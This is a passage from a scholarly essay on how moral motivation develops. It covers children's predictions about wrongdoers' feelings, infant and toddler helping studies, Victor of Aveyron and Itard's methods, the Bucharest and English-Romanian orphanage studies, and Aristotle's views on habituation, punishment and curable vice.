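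Children may flatter themselves when they predict their own remorse, as adults do, and some don't predict any. Krettenauer and colleagues say that more than half of the five- and six-year-olds in this study expected to feel good themselves, although Keller and colleagues' summary implies a somewhat lower share.

Younger children complicate Nunner-Winkler's account further. Yuill, Perner and colleagues (1995), in *Children's changing understanding of wicked desires*, told children about a boy who wanted to hit another boy with a ball and succeeded. Half of the three-year-olds said the boy who threw it was sad, apparently because they thought bad events make people sad. Ten of the twelve five-year-olds said he was happy, because he had got what he wanted, and the seven-year-olds agreed. The ten-year-olds all mentioned something like guilt or regret. The happy answer is therefore partly an advance,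 since the child has realised that feelings depend on what a person wants.

In another of their experiments, children's answers depended on what the experimenter had asked just before. When she first asked whether the boy had got what he wanted, 13 of 16 five-year-olds mostly called him happy. When she first asked whether he had done a good or a bad thing, half of them mostly called him sad. Two children in the earlier experiment called a wrongdoer "naughty-happy".

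Four-year-olds may be right to expect a thief to be happy. Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko cite experiments by Nicole Ruedy and colleagues (2013) in which people predicted they would feel guilty after cheating, but those who cheated felt better than those who did not. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian describe a study of 271 economics and business students in which 31 to 49 per cent, depending on the story, gave happy victimizer answers about dubious business decisions. The researchers did not check whether these students thought the decisions were wrong, so some of them may have seen nothing to feel guilty about.

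The answers do correlate with behaviour. A meta-analysis by Malti and Krettenauer covered 42 studies and, as *When Being Bad Feels Good* reports, more than 8,000 people aged 4 to 20. Those who expected wrongdoers to feel bad behaved less antisocially and, to a smaller extent, more helpfully. But a child's answer isn't a good guide to what he will be like as an adult. Nunner-Winkler followed a group of German children and found that those with stronger moral motivation at nine had slightly weaker moral motivation at eighteen, although she measured it differently at the two ages.

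Keller's reading seems right for most children. They are predicting what a thief feels, and they disapprove of him. Keller's reading does not explain the children who expect to enjoy the stolen chocolate themselves. For them, looking at what children feel and do is more useful than looking at what they predict.

### Hitting and leaving the rug

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists would have agreed with Reader about young children. Lawrence Kohlberg asked boys about dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and graded their reasons. He described three levels of two stages each. At the preconventional level, people think about punishment and then their own advantage. At the conventional level, they think about other people's approval and then law and order. At the postconventional level, they appeal to a social contract and then to universal principles.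 Macmillan's *Children's Moral Values*, a textbook chapter, says that children mostly move from the first level to the second in middle childhood, so a four-year-old would care only about what happens to him.

Carol Gilligan criticised Kohlberg for studying only boys. More importantly here, Kohlberg's former student Elliot Turiel argued that young children already understand much more than Kohlberg's stages allow. Kohlberg's interview about a dying wife tests how well a child can argue about an adult problem, and a child may see that hitting is wrong long before he can argue about such problems.

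Turiel and his colleagues, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* calls social domain theorists, describe a transgression and ask simpler questions about it: how serious it is, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, whether it would be wrong in another school or country, and why. People treat an act as a moral transgression if they think it is wrong whatever an authority says and wherever it happens, and explain that it harms someone or is unfair to them. They treat it as a conventional transgression if they think its wrongness depends on the local rule.

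Judith Smetana (1981) asked 44 preschool children between about two and a half and five about familiar offences. Some, like hitting another child, had a victim, and others, like not sitting on the rug at story time, only broke a nursery rule. The children thought hitting was more serious, and they thought it would be wrong even if there were no rule against it. Many later studies found the same difference, usually of moderate size. Turiel thinks children can see for themselves what is wrong with hitting, because the victim cries, but need a teacher to tell them that leaving the rug matters, because it upsets nobody.

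This is close to what Reader asks of a practitioner, since the child gives the victim's hurt as the reason rather than the teacher's anger. Critics object that the task relies on playground offences. When researchers asked adults about a ship's officer who whipped a drunken sailor three hundred years ago, many excused him because of the customs of the time. So people may not divide rules as neatly as Turiel thought, but the finding that small children can tell what is wrong with hitting still stands. A more serious limitation here is that someone could judge every case correctly and still not care about hitting people, which is why psychologists have also given the task to offenders.

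### Babies and helpful puppets

Some psychologists have claimed that moral evaluation begins well before children can speak. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a puppet that kept failing to climb a steep hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Given a choice between these two characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

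Damian Scarf and colleagues (2012) noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, and suggested that babies simply liked the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, answered with new experiments in which the result depended on whether the climber gazed towards its goal. But other laboratories had trouble reproducing the original result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took detailed advice from Hamlin and found that 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, twice failed to replicate a similar experiment in which a puppet struggles to open a box.

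Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of the hill scene, in 37 laboratories, as part of ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments across laboratories. The 567 babies were between five and a half and ten and a half months old. About 49 per cent of those who saw the climber chose the helper, as would be expected by chance. Babies who instead saw the characters push a lifeless object had no reliable preference either.

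Infants may still have some preference for helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that infants looked more at a helper than at a hinderer, and suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. But the hill experiment did not hold up, so it can't support a claim about inborn morality. Even if it had held up, a baby might like a helpful puppet without taking the climber's difficulty as a reason to do anything himself.

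### What toddlers do about someone in trouble

The evidence from toddlers is better. Warneken and Tomasello (2006) gave 24 eighteen-month-olds several chances to help a stranger, for example by picking up a marker he had dropped and could not reach. Twenty-two of them helped at least once. They were much less likely to pick up the marker when he had thrown it down on purpose, so they were not just tidying up or fetching things for fun.

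Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Michael Tomasello (2012) studied what toddlers want when they help. They measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with tension or interest, while an adult needed something he could not get. The children's pupils narrowed when they helped him, and about as much when they watched another adult help him. When nobody helped, their pupils stayed wider. This suggests that the children wanted the problem solved, whether or not they solved it themselves. Reader says that the aim of ethical action is that things should be all right, and these children seem to have had a simple version of that aim.

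Two-year-olds also behave as if they feel guilty. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* describes an experiment in which toddlers accidentally broke an experimenter's "favourite" toy. Those who tried to repair it or owned up were later quicker to help her with something else, and helped more often. Some of them may just have been more sociable. But if a two-year-old can feel something like guilt, a four-year-old who expects a thief to be happy may just be unable to describe a feeling he already has.

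Toddlers still hit, bite and grab, and their parents spend much of the day stopping them. *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* reports that infants complied at once in 59 per cent of situations where they were hurting someone, compared with 42 per cent where they risked hurting themselves and 46 per cent where they were only causing inconvenience, such as a mess. The infants may have noticed that the other person was upset, or that their mothers were firmer about hitting.

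### When the mother leaves the room

Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, studied how children come to keep a rule that nobody is enforcing. In a typical session, a mother tells her child not to touch some attractive toys on a low shelf, and later asks him to tidy up other toys. Some children obey willingly, as if it were their own idea. Kochanska calls this committed compliance. Others obey only as long as their mother keeps reminding them, which she calls situational compliance. The mother then leaves the child alone with the forbidden toys.

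Kochanska, Katherine Coy and Kathleen Murray (2001) followed 108 children from 14 to 45 months. Children who showed more committed compliance also tended to keep the rules when they were alone, but situational compliance did not predict this. The children found it much easier to leave toys alone than to keep tidying, so a child who resists temptation well may still be poor at keeping at a dull task.

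Temperament makes some difference. In the same study, fearful children and children who were good at holding back impulses showed more committed compliance, mostly when the mother had forbidden something. *Psychopathic Traits in Childhood* likewise links a fearless temperament to problems in developing a conscience, which it defines as a set of internal controls that includes guilt and empathy.

Kochanska and Murray (2000) also found that children had a stronger conscience at early school age if they and their mothers had responded readily to each other and enjoyed each other's company when the children were younger. Kochanska found too that children tended to internalise their mothers' rules less if their mothers relied on threats, anger or physical control. Martin Hoffman's earlier explanation was that saying "look, she's crying because you pushed her" draws a child's attention to the victim,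 while slapping him draws it to the slap. A little pressure may still help, because a child who isn't listening won't take in an explanation.

The treatment a child needs depends partly on temperament. Kochanska (1997) found that gentle discipline in toddlerhood predicted a stronger conscience in fearful children but not in fearless ones, for whom a secure and responsive relationship with the mother was a better predictor. A mild telling-off presumably doesn't worry a fearless child enough to make him think about what he did, and a harsh one may only make him angry, but he may still cooperate with someone he likes. The *Annual Research Review* on early conduct problems describes a related finding by Kochanska and Sanghag Kim that forceful discipline was associated with later behaviour problems in anger-prone toddlers only if they were insecurely attached to the parent.

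These findings are mostly correlations, and some of the influence must run from child to parent, since it is easy to be gentle with a child who listens. Parents also pass on genes, which could explain part of the correlation. And, like the boys in Freedman's experiment, Kochanska's committed child may keep a rule about toys without seeing any moral point in it, perhaps because the rule is his mother's. Still, the findings help with the gap in MacIntyre's account, because a child who willingly takes on his mother's rules has a reason to listen when she explains which of them protect other people.

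### How far outside a young child is

A newborn is outside ethical practice in the first of the four ways, since he has no idea that another person's need could be a reason to act. Two-year-olds are already hard to describe this way. By four, most children know that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, and they can say it is wrong because it hurts.

The second way, having the concepts without being moved, fits few four-year-olds. A child who leaves his toy to help a stranger is moved by something, and his expecting the thief in a story to be happy is only weak evidence that he isn't. The third way fits better. A four-year-old who grabs his sister's chocolate may well be sorry when she cries, and still do it again later. Unlike an adult who lacks self-control, though, he is also still learning what counts as a need. He understands that a crying child needs help, but may have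 no idea why it matters that he promised to play table tennis. Refusal, the fourth way, requires an understanding of ethics that he does not have yet.

After infancy, young children are beginners in ethical practice rather than outside it, though Reader is right that they cannot do what mature moral agents do. A beginner at chess is still playing chess even when he makes illegal moves. Young children need practice and someone they trust who will tell them why the other child is crying. The children in Kochanska's studies had a parent who could do this.

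## Children raised without care, from Victor of Aveyron to the Bucharest orphanages

Some children grow up without moral education. Reader counts such people among the untrained, and their lives may show how much of moral motivation depends on upbringing. The best-known case is Victor of Aveyron, a French boy who came out of the woods around 1800. Much better evidence comes from Romanian children who spent their first months or years in orphanages.

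### A boy from the woods

In 1799, three hunters in southern France caught a boy of eleven or twelve as he climbed a tree to escape. Villagers had seen him years earlier, naked and looking for acorns and roots. He ran away from the widow who took him in, spent the winter in the hills in a ragged shirt, and then walked into a house. Officials brought him to Paris, where Jean Itard, a physician at the national institution for deaf-mutes, took charge of him. Itard's reports of 1801 and 1806 appear together in *Mémoire et rapport sur Victor de l’Aveyron* (2011).

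Parisians had looked forward to seeing the boy marvel at their city. They found a filthy child who rocked back and forth, bit and scratched the people looking after him, and paid almost no attention to anything. Philippe Pinel, an authority on mental illness, noted that the boy could not open a door or climb on a chair to reach food, and that he showed no affection for anyone. Pinel thought he was like the incurable "idiots" at the Bicêtre asylum. Itard thought the boy had been alone since the age of four or five, and compared him to a baby of ten or twelve months who had also picked up some bad habits. In Reader's terms, Pinel thought the boy was naturally defective, while Itard thought he was untrained.

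### Chestnuts and an open window

Itard called the boy Victor and hoped to teach him by giving and withholding sweets, but Victor could not stand sugar. Chestnuts worked better, so Itard hid a chestnut under one of several silver cups, moved the cups around, and let Victor find it. He later replaced the chestnuts with things Victor could not eat, and Victor went on finding them almost as well. This is roughly what MacIntyre hopes will happen to his chess player, although Victor may just have got used to the game.

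Other lessons went badly. Victor got so tired of matching coloured shapes that he threw the cards about, bit his sheets and had convulsions. During one of these fits Itard, who knew that heights terrified Victor, opened a fourth-floor window and held him out over the stones below for a few seconds. Victor, pale and sweating, put the cards back rather badly, then lay on his bed and wept. He never had such violent fits over his lessons again, but he still disliked the work, and Itard admits that Victor could not see its purpose.

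Victor also stole food. When Itard punished him on the spot, Victor learned to steal more discreetly. Itard then began stealing from him, snatching fruit that Victor had earned and eating it in front of him, or secretly emptying his pockets. The thefts stopped. Itard did not conclude that Victor now thought stealing was wrong, since Victor might only have been afraid of losing more food.

### Madame Guérin

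Madame Guérin looked after Victor from day to day. Itard writes that at first Victor saw in her only the hand that fed him. Even after he seemed fond of her, his joy at her return depended less on how long she had been away than on what he had gone without.

Later episodes are harder to explain by self-interest. Victor once ran away, and the police held him for two weeks before Madame Guérin came to fetch him. He fainted when he saw her, then cried out with joy. One of his jobs was to lay the table. When Madame Guérin's husband fell ill and left the house, Victor kept setting a place for him every day, including the day her husband died. Madame Guérin was distraught, and Victor took the setting away and never put it out again. Itard could not tell whether Victor had understood her grief or only thought he had made a mistake.

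In 1806 Itard still called Victor "essentially selfish". Victor enjoyed being useful, but only when it required no sacrifice, and Itard thought that he did not yet feel pity. When Madame Guérin was sad, Victor became sad too, but Itard attributed this to imitation. His judgment may be too harsh. Victor sometimes bit her during the rages that came with puberty, and then asked to kiss the arm he had bitten. He seems to have minded hurting her but been unable to stop himself, though he may also have been afraid of losing her.

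### The dark closet

Victor had stopped stealing, but Itard was still not convinced that the boy had a sense of justice, so he arranged another test. One day, Victor had worked well for more than two hours and expected praise and a reward. Itard suddenly put on an angry face, rubbed out the work he had just praised, threw Victor's books and cards around the room, and dragged him towards a dark closet where he had sometimes been confined. Victor went quietly until he was almost at the door, then braced his hands and feet against the frame. When Itard tried to lift him inside, Victor fought and finally bit his hand.

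Itard was delighted. He took the bite as incontestable proof that Victor could now feel the difference between justice and injustice, and thought he had raised a savage to the level of a moral being.

Itard's best evidence is that Victor had never resisted the closet when he deserved it, but the punishments he deserved were also the ones he expected. A boy who has learned that mistakes lead to the closet and good work leads to treats will be alarmed when good work leads to the closet, whether or not he thinks it unfair. Itard also used all his strength on Victor, who had been biting people since he arrived in Paris. Itard, who had been more careful about the thefts, ran only one trial and badly wanted it to succeed.

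Victor may have resented the injustice, but he was its victim, and people who care nothing for others can still be furious when somebody cheats them. Itard would have learned more by punishing Madame Guérin unfairly in front of Victor, or by giving Victor a treat that another pupil had earned.

### Whether Victor was impaired

Some of Itard's contemporaries thought that Victor's parents had only recently abandoned him because he was mentally disabled. Itard replied that people had seen him in the woods more than five years earlier, that he had 23 scars, many apparently from animal bites, and that he sniffed everything and preferred trotting to walking. This is good evidence that he had lived wild for years, but we can learn little from it about what he was like before. He also had a long scar across his throat, and Itard supposed that someone had tried to kill him and left him for dead. Perhaps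 they did this because he was already strange, but they may have had another reason.

Itard was inconsistent about how isolation had harmed Victor. Mannoni points out in *Itard and his Savage* that Itard sometimes reasoned as if Victor had merely passed the age for learning to speak, and sometimes as if life in the woods had injured his mind. Itard eventually gave up trying to teach him to talk.

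Victor's symptoms alone can't settle whether he was impaired before he was abandoned. He rocked, did not speak, and would get out of bed to put a piece of furniture back in its usual place. This may suggest autism to a modern reader, but severe neglect can have similar effects. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that 26 of 101 children who had spent more than six months in Romanian institutions showed a pattern that resembled autism. The comparison is loose, because these children had entered the institutions as babies, whereas Itard thought Victor had lived with people until he was four or five. If Victor was already impaired when he was abandoned, his lack of pity is little evidence of what a missing upbringing does to moral motivation.

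### Names from a hat

To separate the effects of upbringing from those of an earlier impairment, researchers need similar children who grow up in different homes. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutional care. The researchers recruited 136 children aged between six and 31 months from the six institutions for young children in Bucharest, leaving out those with genetic syndromes, foetal alcohol syndrome or an abnormally small or large head. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how they then drew names from a hat to decide which children would move to foster families and which would stay where they were. The children who moved were 22 months old on average, and the researchers had found and trained their foster families. Another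 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, were the comparison group.

The researchers did not stop children from leaving institutions later, and many of those in usual care did. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age twelve, children in the two groups had spent between 4 and 100 per cent of their lives in institutions. The trial therefore compares an early move to a good home with a later move or none, and probably understates the harm of staying in an institution.

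Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015), in *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys*, examined the children's callous-unemotional traits (low guilt, low empathy and little concern for others) at age twelve. According to Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, children who had been in institutions scored higher on a parents' questionnaire than children raised by their birth parents. The average scores of the foster care and usual care groups did not differ significantly, but children in usual care were 7.2 times more likely to score above a cut-off for very high traits.

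Foster care may have done little for the typical child while preventing a few extreme cases, but the evidence is thin. The cut-off was two standard deviations above the average, so few children can have passed it, and the figure of 7.2 could easily have been much lower or higher. With this cut-off, the researchers could not even show that time in an institution made very high levels of the traits more likely.

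The benefit was clearer for boys than for girls. Tulane University's *Don't want to raise a psychopath?* reports that boys in foster care had lower levels of these traits than boys who were not. The researchers had also filmed the children with their caregivers at 30 and 42 months. Among boys, the caregiver's responsiveness to distress at 42 months statistically accounted for part of the benefit, but the caregiver's warmth did not. The study did not randomize how caregivers responded, though, and a boy who is easy to comfort may get more comfort. The samples are also small once divided by sex, so another study needs to confirm the difference between boys and girls.

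Twelve-year-olds with more callous-unemotional traits also had more symptoms of conduct disorder, a diagnosis for children who persistently hurt people, steal or break serious rules. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that, at sixteen, those who had been randomly assigned to foster care were less irritable than those who had not. But a teenager who loses his temper less often doesn't necessarily care more about other people.

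Nobody can tell whether Victor's difficulties came from neglect or from an impairment he already had. Some of the Bucharest children may also have had impairments that the doctors missed, but because the children were assigned to groups by lot, those impairments should have been spread fairly evenly between the groups. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the change of home is the likely reason. We can't tell which part of the new home mattered, because the children got food, conversation, toys and parents all at once.

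### Six months in an institution

The English and Romanian Adoptees study instead examined whether longer deprivation does more harm. It followed 165 Romanian children whom families in England adopted in the early 1990s, most of them from institutions, and 52 children adopted within the United Kingdom. The study did not assign children at random. But *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* notes that most of the institutionalised children had entered in their first weeks of life, on average at about ten days old. Their parents are therefore unlikely to have given them up because of a visible disability.

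Children who left within six months did about as well as the British adoptees. Those who stayed longer had much higher rates of certain problems, including autistic features and disinhibited social engagement (being overfamiliar with strangers).

Callous-unemotional traits did not follow this pattern. *Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees* (Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter, 2012) used parents' ratings of 135 of the children at fifteen and found no significant link between these traits and the length of deprivation. After taking intelligence and attention problems into account, it also did not find the link with conduct disorder that appeared in Bucharest. Parents of children from the severely depriving institutions rated them, on average, above the usual cut-off for raised traits, but the teenagers did not rate themselves that high. The parents either saw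 a coldness that the teenagers did not see in themselves or mistook awkwardness for coldness.

Among adoptees who had spent more than six months in institutions, those who were still overfamiliar with strangers at about 23 had more callous-unemotional traits than those who were not. So a person can be friendly to everyone while caring rather little about other people. The newest follow-up, by Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, is about how neurodevelopmental problems change over time, not moral motives.

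### Whether moral learning has an age limit

A sensitive period is a stretch of life when an experience has an effect it would not have later, or would have only with much more effort. The jump in risk at six months suggests there may be one for some kinds of social development. There is no similar evidence for callousness, because longer deprivation did not predict it. The Bucharest children were almost two on average when they moved to foster care, so if foster care did prevent the worst cases, it was not too late to help at that age.

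Victor was about twelve when Itard began working with him, and he never learned to speak, but he did become attached to Madame Guérin. His case is sometimes taken as a warning that help can come too late, but Itard attributed his lack of pity to a lack of experience. He thought that to feel for other people's troubles, one must have had similar troubles or be able to imagine them, and Victor knew nothing of most of the things that make people unhappy. If Itard was right, Victor might still have gained that experience at twenty.

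### What a callousness score leaves out

Any claim about a sensitive period for morality would also need a better measure of morality. The questionnaire covers how much guilt and concern a child shows. An affectionate child may get a low score for callousness and still help only the people he is fond of, as Victor did. A high score is also ambiguous, because Pasalich and colleagues describe two kinds of callous children. Some seem to have responded weakly to emotion from the start, while others are emotionally reactive but have learned to suppress their feelings after abuse or neglect. A child of the second kind may know very well why distress matters, because he has suffered so much himself.

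A drop in callousness shows at most that these children have become easier to move emotionally. To find out whether they see the point of ethics, a researcher would have to ask them whether hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and watch what they do when another child cries and they think no adult is looking.

### Care before teaching

Foster parents presumably also teach morality, telling a toddler not to hit and explaining why, so the trial can't separate moral teaching from ordinary care. But the finding about distress suggests that something useful happens before any explanation. When an adult comforts a crying child, the child learns that people respond to crying. In Reader's terms, the child is a patient of ethical practice before being an agent in it. A baby whom nobody comforts never gets that example. But nobody has tested this interpretation, and comfort may simply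 keep a child calm enough to notice other people.

Even rewards may not work without some early care. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning* links deprivation to difficulty learning which things go together, and a child has to learn that sharing earns a sticker before the sticker can encourage him to share. Reader takes this ability for granted in the first step, which uses rewards and penalties to get an outsider to conform.

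Itard came to a similar view in practice. He began by letting Victor eat, sleep and run about as he liked, and only later tried to teach him. He noticed that Victor welcomed him most warmly at times of day when they never had lessons.

There is very little evidence on whether teaching by itself helps older children in care, and what exists is discouraging. Pasalich and colleagues found one randomised trial, in which adolescents in foster care, aged almost fifteen on average, took a six-week course in compassion. Their ratings of their own callousness changed no more than those of adolescents still on the waiting list. However, the course was short, and a mistake in data collection left the trial without parents' ratings afterwards.

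Care probably has to come first, but it does not determine what a child will value. A boy who trusts his parents will also listen if they tell him that some people's pain doesn't count.

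## Aristotle's badly brought-up adult, and what punishment can teach

Victor of Aveyron had almost no upbringing after the age of four or five. Aristotle, teaching in Athens in the fourth century BC, was more interested in people whose upbringing had given them bad habits. He doubted that anyone could argue such people into being good, but he thought laws and penalties could help them. Scholars disagree about how much he expected penalties to achieve.

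### Habits first, lectures later

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that people acquire dispositions by repeatedly acting in similar ways. They become good-tempered or irascible through how they behave when angered, so the habits they form in childhood make "all the difference". *Aristotle’s Political Science and the Training in Pleasures and Pains* (Staysa, 2023) explains how Aristotle contrasts virtue with eyesight. People have sight before they use it, but they become brave only by acting bravely. Nature only makes them capable of acquiring virtues. Aristotle compares acquiring virtues to learning to build houses or play the lyre. He means more than drill, since, as Staysa points out, such practice also teaches people to tell good work from bad.

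Aristotle concludes that lectures on ethics help only people who already have good habits. Ethical reasoning starts from the fact that certain acts are noble (*kalon*, which also means fine or beautiful) or just. He thinks people with a good upbringing have these starting points or can easily get them, even if they can't yet say why the acts are good. For the man who neither has them nor can get them, Aristotle quotes the poet Hesiod, who calls someone useless if he neither knows things himself nor learns from others.

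In Book 10 of the *Ethics*, Aristotle returns to people like this and treats them as the majority. Arguments can encourage young people who already love what is noble, he says, but they can't make most people good, because most people avoid bad acts from fear of the penalty rather than from shame. A man who lives by his emotions won't listen to an argument against them, and wouldn't understand it if he did.

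Aristotle therefore wants laws to regulate how children grow up, and to go on regulating adults. A father's orders lack the force of law. People also hate anyone who opposes their impulses, even rightly, but they don't find a law burdensome in the same way. Aristotle complains that almost every city except Sparta has failed to take this seriously, and has left each man to lay down the law for his own family, like a Cyclops.

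Aristotle attributes the harshest proposals to others. "Some think", he writes, that legislators should appeal to the noble when dealing with people who have good habits, punish those who disobey, and banish the incurable. On this view, pain corrects a bad man as it corrects a beast of burden, and it works best when it is the opposite of the pleasures he loves. Aristotle neither endorses nor rejects this view. The comparison is discouraging, because a donkey can learn from the stick which way to walk without caring whether its load is delivered.

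### How to do a just act before being just

Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts. In Book 2 he considers the objection that anyone who does just acts must already be just, as anyone who writes grammatically must already know grammar.

Aristotle replies that this isn't true even of grammar. A boy may write a correct sentence by luck, or because somebody told him what to write, but he knows grammar only when he writes from his own knowledge. Virtue requires more than knowledge. A table is good if it is well made, whatever the carpenter was thinking, but a just act can come from someone who does not act justly. To act justly, a person must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchangeable character.

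Aristotle's reply removes the contradiction. A boy who returns a borrowed knife because his father insists has done a just act, and he may become just by doing more of them. Reader's account has the same two steps, since her outsider at first only conforms to the standards of ethics. But Aristotle's reply leaves the gap that Vokey found in MacIntyre. Aristotle says that people come to have a firm character, and to choose just acts for their own sake, by doing such acts often, but in this passage he doesn't explain how. After returning many borrowed things, the boy may care about honesty, or he may only have learned to return things when his father is watching.

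### Learning through pleasure

The most influential attempt to fill this gap is Burnyeat's *Aristotle on Learning to be Good* (1980). Burnyeat accepts that a child first needs someone to tell him which acts are noble. The child may even believe what he hears, but he has not really learned it until he values such acts for themselves and enjoys doing them. That takes time and practice, much as the children needed enough mouthfuls of a vegetable before they came to like it.

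Some of what Aristotle writes supports this. In Book 10, he attributes the failings of the many to their having no idea of what is noble and truly pleasant, "since they have never tasted it". He also describes pleasure and pain as the rudders people use to steer the young.

Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, argues against Burnyeat that people learn virtue through pain rather than pleasure. Learners' feelings are still wrong, so they won't enjoy acting well. A man who is too fond of money does not enjoy giving the right amount of it away, and a frightened soldier does not enjoy standing his ground. Aristotle does say that a disciplined life stops being painful once people are used to it, but that doesn't mean it becomes pleasant. Burnyeat's account is also circular. The pleasure he has in mind is that of doing something because it is noble. Only someone who already values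 what is noble can have that pleasure, so it can't be what first teaches him to value it. Staysa reports that Sarah Broadie and Marta Jimenez raise similar objections.

Curzer goes further and argues that good acts are often unpleasant even for good people. Aristotle admits this about courage. He compares the brave man to a boxer, who looks forward to winning but gets hit in the meantime, and concludes that exercising a virtue is not always pleasant, except insofar as it achieves its end. Curzer adds everyday examples, such as punishing one's own child, holding back a hilarious but inappropriate joke, and listening politely to a bore.

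He also rejects the comparison with games, which Burnyeat makes with skiing and MacIntyre with chess. Most people enjoy a game more as they get better at it, and that is partly why it counts as a game. But a person can become very good at controlling his temper and never enjoy doing so. If that is right, MacIntyre's chess-playing child is a poor model for ethics, even if the child does come to enjoy chess.

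### Learning through pain

Curzer proposes that people become good mostly through the pain that goes with acting badly. The many first avoid bad acts because they fear punishment. Some of them internalise the punishment, so that wrongdoing itself begins to hurt, and they then want to do what is noble without yet knowing what that is. When somebody shows them that they have done something base, they feel ashamed and so learn which acts to avoid. For a while they still give in to temptation, but they regret it, and the regret gradually corrects their conduct. A teacher can usefully explain why virtuous acts are virtuous only after this. Curzer admits that this sequence is somewhat speculative.

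Aristotle calls punishment a kind of cure. In Book 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that shame suits the young because they live by their feelings and make many mistakes, and shame restrains them. Christopher Raymond thinks that Aristotle gives shame an important part in moral education, although a fully virtuous person would not need it.

The step from fear to shame is the weakest. Aristotle never says in Book 10 that the many begin to feel shame after enough punishment. He says that laws must cover the whole of life because most people obey necessity, which suggests he expected most of them to keep needing the laws.

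It is also unclear what shame would add. Aristotle defines it as a kind of fear of dishonour, and a man who dreads disgrace as he dreads a beating is still thinking about what will happen to him. If shame also involves hating to have done something base, then a man who feels it already cares about baseness, and Curzer's account has the same circularity he found in Burnyeat's. A man can fear punishment without caring about what is noble, but his fear doesn't explain how he comes to care.

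Courage is a less serious problem for Burnyeat's account than Curzer thinks. A woman nursing a dying friend may be sure that she wants to be there and still find nearly every hour of it painful. She values what she is doing and may take some satisfaction in it, even if the pain is greater. But Burnyeat also claims that nothing else will seem as pleasurable to a virtuous man as the brave or temperate act, and this is hard to believe of a man who is about to die in battle.

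Aristotle probably thought that learners need both pleasure and pain. He says in Book 10 that habits must prepare the student for "noble joy and noble hatred", as a farmer prepares the soil for seed. Later in the same chapter he says that children start with a natural affection for their parents and a disposition to obey, and both feelings might begin there. A girl who loves her father can enjoy pleasing him and be ashamed of disappointing him long before she has any idea what is noble, and she can learn from him what she should enjoy and what she should be ashamed of. This would break the circle, and it agrees with Kochanska's findings about children who willingly take on their mothers' rules.

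The badly brought-up adult may have nobody whose good opinion he wants, and he resents whoever corrects him. Punishment can still make him behave, and after some years he may hardly notice the effort. But the experiments on forbidden toys suggest that people can keep a rule long after the threat has gone without seeing any point in it, so punishment alone is unlikely to give an adult what affection gives a child.

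### The man with no regrets

The many pursue pleasure without much thought, but the intemperate man Aristotle describes in Book 7 pursues excessive pleasures on principle, deliberately choosing them for their own sake. A person who lacks self-control may eat and drink just as much, but he thinks he shouldn't. Aristotle compares the person without self-control to a city that has good laws but ignores them, and the intemperate man to a city that follows bad laws.

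Aristotle calls the intemperate man incurable because he stands by his choices and so is unlikely to repent, and a person who can't repent can't be cured. In the following chapter of Book 7, he compares vice to dropsy, which is continuous, and lack of self-control to epilepsy, which comes in attacks, and adds that vicious people don't recognize their vice. Arguments don't help them because arguments have to start from some view of what is worth pursuing, as mathematical proofs start from unproved hypotheses, and vice has destroyed the correct view. This is why lectures were no use to people with bad habits.

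Regret matters here because a person who feels it already partly wants to change. A thief who regrets his theft may think he deserved to go to prison, while one who has no regrets will probably think he was careless and plan the next theft better.

This man has bad values in place of ethical ones, and he is not quite outside ethics in any of the four ways described earlier. He doesn't simply lack ethical concepts, because he has views about how people should live and acts on them. Nor is he refusing an ethics he understands, since he thinks he is right.

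### The bad man who cannot bear to be alone

In Book 9, however, Aristotle describes bad people very differently. They want one thing and have an appetite for another. They look for company because when they are alone they remember the terrible things they have done and expect to do more of them. Some kill themselves. He says bad people are "burdened with regret". If regret makes a person curable, these people are curable, which is hard to reconcile with Book 7.

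Solis, in *Curable and Incurable Vice in Aristotle*, reviews the attempts to reconcile the two descriptions. Broadie thinks bad people's better wishes are idle, like a wish to be immortal, and never affect what they do. Jozef Müller thinks bad people have no settled idea of the good and follow whatever seems pleasant at the time. Terence Irwin and Thomas Brickhouse suggest that the bad man starts out calm and calculating, but his appetites grow until they wreck his plans. Solis objects that a lack of discipline in pursuing pleasure doesn't make people hate their lives and kill themselves.

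Solis's own solution is that Aristotle is describing two kinds of bad people, which Solis illustrates with two invented characters. Igor and Connor both grow up indulging themselves and decide that pleasure is what life is for. Igor never meets anyone who lives differently. Connor goes on holiday to a place where people look down on overindulgence, gradually learns to see the value of moderation, and then goes home and relapses. He still wishes to live moderately, but the wish is too weak to affect what he does, though strong enough to make him disgusted with himself. Solis thinks Connor is curable and Igor is not.

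Aristotle sometimes seems to have such a distinction in mind. He says that a man whose friend has turned bad should try to reform the friend's character, and give him up only if he is incurable. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, his other main work on ethics, he separates intemperate people who are hard to cure from those whom no punishment can cure.

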